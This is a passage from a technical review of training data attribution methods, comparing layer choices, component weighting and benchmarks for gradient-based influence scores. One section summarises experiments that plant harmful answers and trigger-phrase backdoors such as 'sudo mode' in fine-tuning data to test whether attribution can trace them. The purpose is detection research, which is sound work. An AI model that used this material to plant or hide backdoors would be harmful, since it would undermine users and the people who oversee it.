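The best depth depended on the score as well as the model. On RoBERTa-Large, TracIn did best with the embeddings, cosine similarity with the third quarter and DataInf with the last quarter. But the output layer came last or tied for last in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and score. This supports Yeh and colleagues' warning, although the cancellation ratio doesn't explain that result well.

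#### Random removal on Llama

With scores averaged over layers and validation examples, no choice of layers on Llama beat removing 30% of the data at random. The best, DataInf on the second quarter of the layers, had a win rate of 0.64, about the same as random removal. The most successful alternative to averaging, which combined cosine scores by rank, reached 0.65 against 0.64 for random removal. It did better than random removal on four tasks and worse on the other four. In recognising duplicate questions, its accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 80.2% for random removal and 84.4% for the perfect filter.

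Many of Llama's mislabelled examples had very high scores instead of very low ones, so the filter kept them. Vitel and Chhabra suggest that this happened because Llama has only 16 layers, while the other models have 24 to 32. They tested only four models, from different families, so they can't separate the effect of depth from that of other differences.

A follow-up used just one LoRA matrix from each of two middle layers, chosen because these matrices had been best at detecting wrong labels. Some of the resulting scores did better than random removal. The best had an average rank of 6.8 among the methods compared, compared with 9.4 for random removal, but both ranks varied widely between tasks and seeds.

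### Combining scores by rank or by votes

Each training example has a separate score for every layer and every validation example. The usual approach averages them all, so a few large scores can outweigh the rest. Vitel and Chhabra propose two alternatives that use only the ranking of the training examples.

The Rank method sorts the training examples separately for each pair of layer and validation example, then adds up each example's positions. The Vote method uses only the bottom of each list, giving $k$ votes to the lowest-scoring example, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero, where $k$ is the number of examples to remove. The filter then removes the examples with the most votes.

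Suppose three layers score three training examples against one validation example, and the third layer has much longer gradients than the others.

| Training example | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Average | Sum of positions | Votes with $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | −1 | −2 | 20 | 5.7 | **4** | **5** |
| Correct, first | 0 | 1 | −40 | **−13** | 5 | 4 |
| Correct, second | 1 | 2 | 50 | 17.7 | 9 | 0 |

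Averaging would remove the first correct example because of a single large negative score. Rank and Vote would both remove the mislabelled one, since two of the three layers put it at the bottom. Rank and Vote differ when an example is at the bottom of half the lists and the top of the others. Under Rank, its positions average out to the middle, but under Vote it still gets many votes. Vote therefore probably helps with mislabelled examples with very high scores for some validation examples and very low scores for others.

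On Mistral, Vote made much more difference than the choice of layers. The table shows TracIn's accuracy after filtering, averaged here from Vitel and Chhabra's figures for the eight tasks. The same average is 73.6% for random removal and 81.9% for the perfect filter.

| Weights used for TracIn | Averaging | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn-WE, top 10 | 75.1 | 77.9 |
| First quarter of the layers | 75.2 | 78.6 |
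| Second quarter | 73.3 | 78.2 |
| Third quarter | 70.8 | 77.7 |
| Last quarter | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Output layer | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| All parts together | 70.2 | 78.3 |

With averaging, using all layers gave about the same accuracy on every task as using the output layer alone, most likely because the output layer's large gradients dominated the average. With Vote, using all layers came within 0.3 points of the best group of layers, so a user would lose little accuracy by not choosing a group. Vote also reduced the gap between the best group and the output layer from 5 points to less than 1.

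In Vitel and Chhabra's overall ranking of methods on Mistral, using Vote moved TracIn on the output layer from rank 12 to rank 1, a rank shared by eleven combinations of layers and scores. Its win rate was 0.75. The highest was 0.84, for DataInf with Vote on the first quarter of the layers.

The output layer's rise must come from how the method combines validation examples, because a single layer leaves no layers to combine. Rank and Vote also ignore validation examples that the model got wrong, which the ordinary average includes. These examples tend to have the longest gradients, and no experiment separates the effect of leaving them out from the effect of voting. An engineer investigating one prediction could still use Vote to combine layers, but has only one test example, so this result gives no reason to expect Vote to improve the output layer's performance.

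Vote didn't always help. It lowered accuracy for cosine similarity on Mistral, where accuracy with the second quarter of the layers fell from 74.5% to 72.5%. On Llama, it raised the accuracy of TracIn with the output layer from 68.9% to 71.7%, still below the 76.3% from random removal.

### Estimating accuracy without retraining

Testing each layer by retraining is slow, so Vitel and Chhabra looked for a faster indicator. Their Noise Detection Rate (NDR) is the share of planted wrong labels that fall within the part of the ranking to be removed. Of 4,500 training examples, 900 have wrong labels and the filter removes 1,350. If the filter removes 540 of the 900, the NDR is 60%. A random ranking would give about 30%.

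For scores combined by averaging, the NDR had a rank correlation of 0.4 to 0.7 with accuracy after retraining, depending on the model and score. With Vote, the correlation on Mistral was 0.8 to 0.9 for TracIn and DataInf, but only 0.4 for cosine similarity. With Vote on Llama, it was 0.5 to 0.6 for TracIn and DataInf and 0.2 for cosine similarity. The NDR is therefore much more useful than the cancellation ratio for choosing layers, though choosing between layers with similar NDRs would still require retraining.

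Predictably, removing more wrong labels tends to produce a better classifier. The measure also requires knowing which labels are wrong, so a developer would first have to plant errors in their own data. The layers that are useful for finding randomly flipped labels may not be useful for finding the source of a false statement or a harmful behavior.

### The best depth for generated answers

Vitel and Chhabra also tested Qwen and Mistral models on text generation, without planting errors in the training data. They used the tasks that Kwon and colleagues designed for DataInf, in which the highest-scoring training examples should belong to the same category as the test example. The scores were usually most accurate around layers 20 to 24, out of 28 in Qwen and 32 in Mistral. Early layers did worse, and accuracy usually fell in the last few. For finding wrong labels on Mistral, however, the first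 half of the network had worked best. Because the two tests differ in both the task and the definition of success, we can't tell which difference changed the best layers. Still, a developer who chose layers by planting wrong labels could easily choose the wrong ones for tracing generated answers.

The $B$ matrix of the LoRA adapter on the value projection did well in both tests and gave the strongest scores in most settings. Vitel and Chhabra recommend it as the default, but their adapters covered only the query and value projections, so they could not compare it with the MLP matrices or the other two attention projections.

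## Selecting or weighting components by measurement

Cancellation and gradient size have both been poor predictors of which layers work best. A developer can instead measure how well each component retrieves known examples, then keep the best components or give each one its own weight. Hinterleitner and colleagues selected components of a language model this way. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) learned weights for the parts of image and text models.

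### Finding the original of a paraphrase

Hinterleitner and colleagues worked with AMD-OLMo-1B-SFT and 988 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset that was part of the model's fine-tuning data. Each example has one prompt, with a median length of 21 tokens, and one answer, with a median length of 369. They turned each training example into two test examples:

- **Paraphrased:** GPT-4o-mini reworded both the prompt and the answer. "Can brain cells move?" became "Are brain cells capable of moving?"
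- **Model-generated:** AMD-OLMo-1B-SFT wrote its own answer to the reworded prompt.

The five candidates for each test example were the original and the four other training examples that BM25 ranked closest. A component passed if the original's gradient had the highest cosine similarity with the test example's gradient. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

A training step on a paraphrase should change the model in much the same way as a step on the original, so a set of gradients that can't be used to pick out the original from four similar texts is unlikely to give reliable influence rankings. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because a score could match every paraphrase to its original and still be wrong about what caused a prediction.

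The table gives the accuracy for each type of component, averaged over the 16 layers.

| Component | Parameters per matrix | Paraphrased | Model-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP gate projection | 16.8 million | 0.992 | 0.256 |
| MLP up projection | 16.8 million | 0.991 | 0.247 |
| MLP down projection | 16.8 million | 0.993 | 0.235 |
| Attention query projection | 4.2 million | 0.976 | 0.255 |
| Attention output projection | 4.2 million | 0.992 | 0.245 |
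| Attention key projection | 4.2 million | 0.916 | 0.208 |
| Attention value projection | 4.2 million | 0.980 | 0.198 |
| Embedding layer | 103 million | 0.993 | 0.231 |
| Full gradient | 1.2 billion | 0.993 | 0.218 |

The paraphrased version is too easy to be much use for comparing layers, since almost every component passes. The full gradient failed on about seven of the 988 test examples, and some of those examples were faulty. For instance, when a prompt asked for a translation from German, GPT-4o-mini translated the sentence instead of rewording the request.

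The model-generated version is so hard that several results are close to guessing. With 988 test examples, the standard error at chance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{988}}\approx 0.013$$

The full gradient's accuracy of 0.218 is 1.4 standard errors above the chance rate of 0.20, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The value projections' accuracy of 0.198 is indistinguishable from chance, although Hinterleitner and colleagues describe it as worse. The gate and query projections have accuracies more than four standard errors above chance, so they carry some information, but selecting with them still gives the wrong candidate about three times out of four.

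Matrix size doesn't explain the differences. The embedding matrix has six times as many parameters as an MLP matrix but did slightly worse, and the four attention matrices are all the same size but have scores ranging from 0.198 to 0.255.

Depth affected accuracy only for the model-generated answers. Accuracy was highest in the first and last layers and dipped in the middle. Towards the top of the network, it rose again for the MLP matrices but not for most of the attention matrices. Hinterleitner and colleagues suggest that the middle layers process text more abstractly and so keep less information about a particular training example. The pattern resembles the U shape that Ran and colleagues found in the variety of hidden states. But every average in the table is within 0.06 of chance, and each matrix's accuracy has a standard error of at least 0.013, so some of the variation between neighbouring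 layers is probably noise.

#### Why the model's own answers are harder

Part of the difficulty may come from how probabilities work. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to a certain prompt. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y) = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = 0$$

The gradient of an answer's total loss is $-\nabla\log p(y)$. If the model samples its answers from $p$, the dot product of any candidate's gradient with the answer's gradient, including the original's, averages zero over all the answers the model might give. Training on the original can make some answers more likely only by making others less likely, so a negative score for the original can be correct if the model's own answer differs enough from the original answer. The low accuracy may therefore be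 partly due to how training works rather than to a defect in the gradients, though no experiment has tested this.

It is also unproven that the original caused the model's answer. The developers trained the model on 1.3 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on four datasets, so it could have learned about brain cells from many other documents. Nobody removed the original and retrained the model to check. The accuracy for model-generated answers therefore measures how often the original has the most similar gradient, not how often the attribution is right.

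### Greedy selection

There are far too many combinations of components to test them all, so Hinterleitner and colleagues ran a greedy search on the dot products they had stored for each component:

1. Start with no components.
2. Add each unused component to the current set in turn, compute the cosines from the stored dot products, and record the retrieval accuracy.
3. Keep the component that gives the highest accuracy.
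4. Repeat until the set reaches a chosen size.

Adding all 113 components in this way means testing 6,441 sets, which took only a few minutes.

A small example shows how a subset can do better than the full gradient. Suppose there are three components and four test examples, each with just one rival to the original. The numbers show how far the original scores above the rival, so the component succeeds when the number is positive. (Assume that all gradients in a component have the same length, so that these numbers simply add up.)

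| Components | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| C | −4 | −2 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| A, B and C | −2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The search picks A, then B, and reaches perfect accuracy. Adding C brings in large errors and halves the score.

The real search showed a similar pattern. With paraphrases, accuracy peaked at 0.998 using less than 5% of the parameters. With model-generated answers, a small subset reached about 0.36. In both cases, adding more components eventually lowered accuracy towards that of the full gradient.

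#### Choosing and scoring on the same examples

The search picks the components that score best on the 988 test examples, and Hinterleitner and colleagues report accuracy on those same examples. They describe no separate set for checking the choice, so some of the improvement must be luck. Even if all 113 components produced independent random guesses, the best one would probably score about 0.23, and each component added would give the search more chances to fit noise.

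Luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise to 0.36, because the gate projections average 0.256 without any selection of layers. But 0.36 overestimates the accuracy on new test examples by an unknown amount. The researchers could get a fair estimate by choosing components using half of the test examples and measuring accuracy on the other half, which would take minutes with the stored dot products.

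The gain with paraphrases, from 0.993 to 0.998, is small. It means getting about five more of the 988 test examples right, and some of the failures came from faulty paraphrases.

### Selection compared with random projection

*Select or Project?* presents selection as an alternative to compressing the full gradient by projection. Hinterleitner and colleagues found that selection was more accurate, which follows almost automatically from how projection works. In the paraphrased setting, a projection to 1% of the original length reproduced the full gradient's cosines with a similarity of at least 0.999, so it also reproduced the full gradient's mistakes. The accuracy comparison is therefore effectively between the selected components and the full gradient.

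Selection was also much faster in their experiments. The table gives the time on H100 GPUs for the paraphrased setting. The last column is their estimate for a system with enough disk space to store gradients instead of recomputing them.

| Method | Hours, recomputing gradients | Hours, storing gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products and greedy search | 4 | |
| Projection to 1% of the parameters | 158 | 53 |
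| Projection to 5% of the parameters | 765 | 255 |

The paper's figure of over 900 hours for projection adds together the 1% and 5% runs, but a user would need only one. More importantly, 1% of this model's parameters is about 12 million numbers and 5% is 60 million, while methods such as TRAK and LESS keep only thousands. Xia and colleagues tried lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 for LESS. Longer projections led to better selections of training data, but even 1,024 numbers did better than random selection, though they ran each setting only once.

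A projection of the usual length would take far less time. Lengthening the projection from 1% to 5% added 607 hours, or about 152 hours per percentage point. Subtracting 152 from the 158 hours for the 1% projection leaves about 6 hours that don't depend on length. At the same rate, a projection to 8,192 numbers would add about six minutes, for a total of roughly 6 hours, compared with 4 for the greedy search. By this rough extrapolation, the greedy search would lose most of its speed advantage.

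However, storing the gradient for a subset with 5% of the parameters takes about 240 MB per training example at four bytes per number, while storing 8,192 numbers takes 33 kB. The greedy search avoided this problem because it compared each test example with only five candidates and kept only the dot products. Searching the whole dataset repeatedly would require storing the selected gradients or computing them again. Selection also saves little computation if it includes components in the early layers.

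Developers can combine the two approaches by selecting components and then projecting their gradients. SimpleLoRIF does this with the last four layers, though its designers chose them by testing a few depths rather than searching over individual matrices.

### Learned weights

Selection either keeps a component or drops it. Li and colleagues instead give each group of parameters, such as a layer or a single matrix, a weight that can take any non-negative value. For a plain dot product, the score becomes

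$$s(z) = \sum_j w_j\; g_{\text{test},j}\cdot g_{z,j}$$

where $j$ runs over the groups. The general version also works with scores that correct for curvature:

$$s(z) = g_{\text{test}}^\top\, \mathrm{Diag}(w)\, K\, g_z$$

$\mathrm{Diag}(w)$ multiplies every entry of the test gradient by its group's weight. $K$ is the inverse curvature, or the identity matrix for a plain dot product. The weights apply only to the test gradient so that a program can compute $Kg_z$ once for each training example and reuse it when the weights change.

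To see why unequal weights might help, suppose each group's score is the true influence multiplied by a sensitivity $\alpha_j$, plus random noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$. If the noise is independent between groups, the signal-to-noise ratio of the weighted sum is proportional to

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\alpha_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}$$

If two groups are equally sensitive, with $\alpha = 1$, but have noise variances of 1 and 4, adding them with equal weights gives a ratio of 4/5, or 0.8. Dropping the noisy group raises the ratio to 1, and giving it a weight of 0.25 raises the ratio to 1.25, the maximum. In general, the best weight is proportional to $\alpha_j/\sigma_j^2$. In this model, the full gradient can do worse than a subset, as it did in the greedy search, but weighting a group well is better than leaving it out.

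#### Learning without correct answers

The true influences are unknown, so Li and colleagues can't calculate these weights directly. They treat the training examples that currently score highest as if they were the real contributors, and choose weights that make those examples stand out. If $s_i$ is the score of training example $i$, they maximise

$$\frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

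averaged over several hundred test examples. The numerator is the average of the $k$ highest scores. The denominator measures the size of all the scores together, which should be mostly noise if only a few training examples matter. After each update, the algorithm finds the top $k$ again with the new weights. The optimisation takes less than a minute because, as in the greedy search, the program computes each group's contribution in advance.

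This objective needs no labels or retraining, but it can reward the wrong components. Suppose two of four training examples contributed equally to a prediction. One component correctly gives the four examples scores of (5, 5, 0, 0). Another gives (0, 0, 10, 0) because the third example has an unusually long gradient. With $k=1$, the objective is $5/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.71, for the correct component and 1 for the misleading one, so the learned weights would favour the misleading component. With $k=2$, the objective is still 0.71 for the correct component but falls to 0.5 for the misleading one.

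Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights inherit some of the biases of the method that supplies the initial ranking. The choice of $k$ can also determine whether weighting helps. On a dataset of 600 images, weighting the dot product with $k=100$ reduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) from 0.093 to 0.062, while a better $k$ raised it to 0.118. Li and colleagues used separate data for training the model, learning the weights and testing the result, but list no separate data for choosing $k$. If they chose $k$ with the test data, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

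They also tried an objective similar to paraphrase retrieval. They cropped, flipped or recoloured a training image, used the result as a test example, and chose weights that raised the original's score. On a dataset of paintings, this increased the LDS of the dot product from 0.176 to 0.223, slightly more than the main objective did. It also improved the other four methods they tested, though usually by less than the main objective did. Because LDS compares scores with retrained models, these results are better evidence for the idea behind the paraphrase test than retrieval accuracy alone. However, they come only from images and from a model that had trained on the originals.

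#### Differences within an image model

Before learning any weights, Li and colleagues measured how much the LDS varies with the part of the network used. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on 5,000 paintings in two styles. The model's network has "down" blocks that process the image at lower and lower resolution, and "up" blocks that restore the resolution. They divided the LoRA parameters into 128 groups and calculated the LDS from each group's gradients alone.

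Two of the up blocks did much better than the rest of the network, with an average LDS of 0.056 per group. Within the attention blocks, the output projections did better than the query, key and value projections that connect the image to the text prompt.

They argue that this pattern is a stable property of the model, because the lists of group scores from different datasets and attribution methods had an average cosine similarity of 0.689. For the learned weights, the average was 0.845. These numbers are less convincing than they look, because lists of mostly positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity. Two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

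The better evidence is that weights learned on one dataset also work on another. On a set of anime images, the dot product's LDS was 0.105 without weights, 0.136 with weights learned on those images, and 0.135 with weights learned on the paintings.

#### Separate weights for subject and style

A generated picture may take its subject from one set of training images and its style from another. Li and colleagues tested whether different weights could separate the two. They trained Stable Diffusion on 600 synthetic images, 20 for each of ten Pokémon, ten artistic styles and ten backgrounds. They learned the weights for style from images generated with prompts that named a style but no subject or background, and learned the weights for subject and background in the same way.

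They then generated images from prompts that combined all three elements, such as a watercolour of the Pokémon Eevee in a bamboo forest. The table gives the percentage of the ten highest-ranked training images that matched each element. None of the test's subjects, styles or backgrounds had appeared in the prompts used to learn the weights.

| Weights | Same subject | Same style | Same background |
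|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 61.8 | 17.5 |
| Learned for subject | **50.6** | 30.6 | 18.4 |
| Learned for style | 15.2 | **73.0** | 10.9 |
| Learned for background | 29.8 | 41.4 | **26.6** |

Each set of weights worked best for its own element. Without weights, style dominated the results, so an artist checking whether a model had copied a character might see mostly images in the same style. The subject weights would help in that case. Like other tests of this kind, this one counts a matching image as correct whether or not removing it from the training data would have changed the generated picture.

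#### Gains on images and text

The weights improved every method in the main experiments. The table shows selected LDS results, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±0.01. ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 are image classifiers, and DAS is an attribution method for diffusion models.

| Model | Method | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Dot product | 0.114 | 0.239 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.169 | 0.233 |
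| ViT-B/16 | Dot product | 0.097 | 0.176 |
| ViT-B/16 | TRAK | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| Stable Diffusion, paintings | Dot product | 0.176 | 0.220 |
| Stable Diffusion, paintings | DAS | 0.305 | 0.316 |
| GPT2-small | Dot product | 0.063 | 0.092 |
| GPT2-small | TRAK | 0.127 | 0.146 |
| GPT2-small | LoGra | 0.114 | 0.129 |
| GPT2-small | EK-FAC, with LoGra's projection | 0.151 | 0.183 |

Weighting improved the plain dot product more than it improved TRAK in each model. This makes sense because TRAK's division by curvature already reduces the contribution of some groups, leaving less for the weights to correct. In ResNet-18, the weighted dot product did better than unweighted TRAK, but in GPT2-small, weighting closed less than half of the gap between the dot product and TRAK. One weight per group can't correct for differences in curvature within a group, and these differences seem to matter more in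 the language model.

The weights also helped on tests unrelated to LDS. In ViT-B/16, they raised the AUC for finding mislabelled images from 0.713 to 0.836 with the dot product. The tail-patch score measures the effect of one more training step on the top-ranked examples. In GPT2-small, the weights raised this score from 4.66% to 5.60% with the dot product, but only from 7.77% to 7.88% with TRAK.

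Li and colleagues used only the tail-patch test for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the largest language model in the study. The score rose from 0.04% to 0.65% for the dot product and from 1.78% to 1.92% for LoGra. They assumed that the model's training data included the web texts they searched, so this result shows that the retrieved texts were more useful for further training but doesn't show that those texts caused the model's outputs.

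### Why studies disagree about the best components

The value projections were at chance when Hinterleitner and colleagues tested model-generated answers. Yet Vitel and Chhabra found that LoRA adapters on the value projections caught the most wrong labels and recommended them as the default. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Hinterleitner and colleagues | Vitel and Chhabra |
|---|---|---|
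| Goal | Find the original text | Find wrong labels |
| Test examples per ranking | 1 | Up to 500 |
| Candidates per ranking | 5 | Up to 4,500 |
| Gradients | Full weight matrices | LoRA adapters on query and value projections |
| Model's output | An answer, often hundreds of tokens long | One class label |

The same component could be close to chance in one study and among the best in the other largely because the studies use different numbers of test examples. Suppose its scores for one test example separate right from wrong labels by only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The component would be nearly useless for a single prediction. But if the noise is independent between test examples, averaging over 500 of them increases the separation to $0.1\times\sqrt{500}$, or about 2.2 standard deviations, which is enough to find most of the wrong labels.

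The use of LoRA may matter too. The most successful adapter matrix was $B$, whose gradient keeps the whole error signal but only a compressed version of the activation. Flipping a training example's label changes its error signal but not its activations, so the $B$ gradient keeps the part that shows the mistake. Telling an original apart from four similar texts depends more on details of the wording, many of which are in the activations. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by comparing adapter gradients with full gradients on the same task.

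Vitel and Chhabra used adapters only on the query and value projections, so the two studies directly conflict only on whether the query or the value projection is better.

The difference between generating text and choosing a class label probably isn't the main cause, because the value adapters also did well when Vitel and Chhabra tested generated answers. But they counted any training example from the right category as correct, such as one with the same type of maths problem, whereas Hinterleitner and colleagues counted only the original example.

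Studies may disagree about which layers work best because they used different tasks and models. For finding wrong labels, the best layers were often in the first half or the middle of the network. For finding training examples of the same category, they were usually around two-thirds to four-fifths of the way up. For model-generated answers, the first and last layers were best.

The goal alone can change which components work best, so even one model may have no single best set. In the experiment with subject and style weights, the model, training images, test images and attribution method all stayed the same. Using subject weights instead of no weights more than doubled the share of retrieved images with the right subject but halved the share with the right style.

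The size of a layer's scores can't replace a test on the intended task. In *LAYERIF*, Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025) add up each layer's positive influence scores to decide how much of the layer to prune, and they interpret a high total as a sign that the layer is undertrained. But a layer with a high total could still rank the candidate training examples badly. A developer who wants to trace false statements would do better to plant some in the fine-tuning data, choose components by how well they find one half of them, and check the choice on the other half.

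## What the benchmarks test and what they show

Attribution methods are tested against the outputs of retrained models, examples planted in the training data, or texts that state the fact in question. A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Most researchers used only one set of layers in their tests, so their results are better evidence about gradients in general than about the choice of layers.

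### Retraining on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests many training examples with each retraining run. Researchers draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, often half of it each time. They train a model on each subset and record its output on the test example, $f(S_j)$, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An attribution score $s_i$ estimates the effect of one training example, so the prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between actual and predicted outputs, which researchers then average over many test examples:

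$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big[f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)\big],\;\Big[\sum_{i\in S_1}s_i,\dots,\sum_{i\in S_m}s_i\Big]\Big)$$

Suppose four training examples have scores of 5, 1, 0 and −3, and four models each train on two of them.

| Training examples used | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 6 | −1.0 |
| First and fourth | 2 | −1.6 |
| Second and third | 1 | −1.4 |
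| Third and fourth | −3 | −2.2 |

The prediction gets the middle two in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8. Adding 10 to every example's score would leave the LDS unchanged, because every subset has the same size, so a high LDS doesn't show that an example with a positive score helps. The LDS also depends on all the scores, while someone investigating one answer reads only the few highest-scoring examples.

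Random training noise limits the LDS that any method can reach. Suppose the real effects of the subsets have variance $\sigma_S^2$, the noise has variance $\sigma_N^2$, and researchers average $k$ models per subset. Even perfect predictions would then have a correlation of only

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_N^2/k}}$$

with the measured outputs. (Rank correlation behaves similarly.) If the noise variance is nine times that of the real effects, the limit is 0.32 with one model per subset and 0.60 with five. An LDS of 0.2 could therefore reflect a poor method or a noisy experiment, and scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

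Jiao and colleagues consider this much retraining infeasible beyond smaller language models. But the retrained models don't depend on the attribution method, so a researcher can reuse them to test any number of layer choices, computing only new scores for each.

### Planted harmful answers, categories and triggers

Planting examples avoids most of the retraining. Researchers fine-tune one model on data that contains a known group, such as harmful answers, and check whether a test example from that group retrieves other members. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, ran three tests of this kind on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B chat models:

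- **Harmful data:** 20 harmful examples among 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones.
- **Categories:** sentences expressing five emotions, ten types of sentence edit, and ten types of maths problem.
- **Backdoors:** harmful requests that the model answers only if they end with a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode". A correct match has the same trigger as the test example.

The researchers compared the gradient dot product, LiSSA and DataInf with retrieval by the similarity of final-layer hidden states. They took all the gradients from LoRA adapters on the query and value projections and didn't vary the layers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked training example for Llama-2-7B came from the right group. The chance rates assume a random choice from the training set.

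| Test | Chance | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, half of the data | 50 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful, a quarter of the data | 25 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful, 8% of the data | 8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 20 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence edits | 10 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Maths problems | 10 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
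| One trigger | 50 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Five triggers | 17 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

The gradient scores did badly. The dot product's accuracy was 0.1%, where guessing would get 8%, so it almost always put a harmless example first. A likely reason is that a few harmless examples had very long gradients, since none of the three gradient scores divides by length. The experiment doesn't include gradient cosines, so it can't show whether the problem is the gradients themselves or the lack of normalisation.

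Hidden states did less well at finding the whole group. With 8% harmful data, 51% of the top 20 examples they retrieved for Llama were harmful, and 16% for Mistral. A developer who wanted to delete all the harmful examples would have missed most of them for Mistral.

The dot product did well on maths problems and badly on sentence edits, the reverse of its results in Kwon and colleagues' study. The studies used different model sizes and somewhat different measures, but a reversal this large suggests that details of the fine-tuning matter a great deal.

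#### Why the scores failed

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the curvature correction does almost nothing. They argue that the Hessian $H$ of a model fine-tuned with LoRA has low rank, so that

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx \frac{1}{\lambda}I$$

and the influence function reduces to a dot product. LiSSA and the dot product did give nearly the same results. But the series expansion in their proof works only if the largest curvature is smaller than the damping $\lambda$, which low rank doesn't guarantee. With a curvature of 4 and damping of 0.25, the exact inverse is 0.24, while the approximation gives 4. The correction also made a large difference to the LDS in the *LoRIF* experiments on GPT2-small.

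The results also suggest that gradients become unreliable as training converges. Hidden states stayed highly accurate throughout fine-tuning, while the accuracy of gradient scores was low and unstable.

They consider the most fundamental explanation to be that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the harmless data barely changed the rate at which attacks succeeded, while the harmful data raised it by 91 percentage points. The distance moved is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, but an influence function doesn't use that distance. It multiplies the parameter change by the test gradient, so direction matters, and two changes of the same length can have opposite effects on the test loss.

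### Tracing facts to the texts that state them

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first quantitative benchmark for finding the training examples from which a model learned a fact. One of its two datasets, FTRACE-TREX, uses Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts they state. The researchers looked for facts that a pretrained model didn't know, fine-tuned it on sentences stating them, and counted those sentences as the right answers. To save computation, each method ranked only a small set of candidates guaranteed to include the right answers.

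BM25 did better than both gradients and hidden states, even after the researchers tuned the gradient method, including its choice of layers and checkpoints. The data favoured BM25 because the sentences shared many words with the test examples, and because the model had partly learned some of the facts before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning added little.

Their other dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, removes both advantages. It has 5,000 invented entities, each with four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". The links between them are random, so the model can't infer a fact from anything it already knows. Gradients and hidden states were much more competitive with BM25 on this dataset, especially when the wording varied.

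*FASTTRACK* (2024) gives an example of how word overlap misleads. For a test statement that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month, the second text BM25 retrieved had almost the same wording but contradicted the statement with a figure of 95 million. Paraphrasing also greatly reduced BM25's accuracy. TracIn missed supporting examples that posed the question in a different form.

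#### A search through all the pretraining data

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested TrackStar without filtering the candidates. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web texts, and searched all of it for the sources of 5,415 facts. They used gradients from every layer except the token embeddings. They grouped the layers into eight blocks and compressed attention and MLP gradients separately, which gave 65,536 numbers per text. They didn't test any other choice of layers.

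The evaluation used two standards to judge the retrieved texts. For the first, another language model judged whether a text stated the fact. The table gives the share of facts with such a text in the top ten, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first such text. The second standard was the tail-patch score, which uses one extra training step on each retrieved text. Both gradient scores in the table include a correction for the optimiser.

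| Method | MRR | Fact stated in top ten | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | **0.687** | **84.5%** | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | **+2.11%** |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that state the fact, while TrackStar was much better at finding texts that change the model's prediction. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences annotated as stating the fact.

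Many of the texts TrackStar retrieves seem to support a guess rather than a fact. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top text was a biography of another man named Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may use associations between names and nationalities when it lacks information about the person. Other retrieved texts were irrelevant, such as an announcement for a podcast about comics, which was the top text for the city where Cadillac was founded.

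The tail-patch score favours gradient methods, because a gradient score itself estimates the effect of one more training step. The tail-patch score also measures a text's effect on the finished model. That effect may be small if the model already learned the fact from that text early in training. So TrackStar's higher tail-patch score doesn't show that the model originally learned the facts from the texts TrackStar retrieved. The two standards agreed more in larger models and with more training, as TrackStar retrieved more texts that stated the fact.

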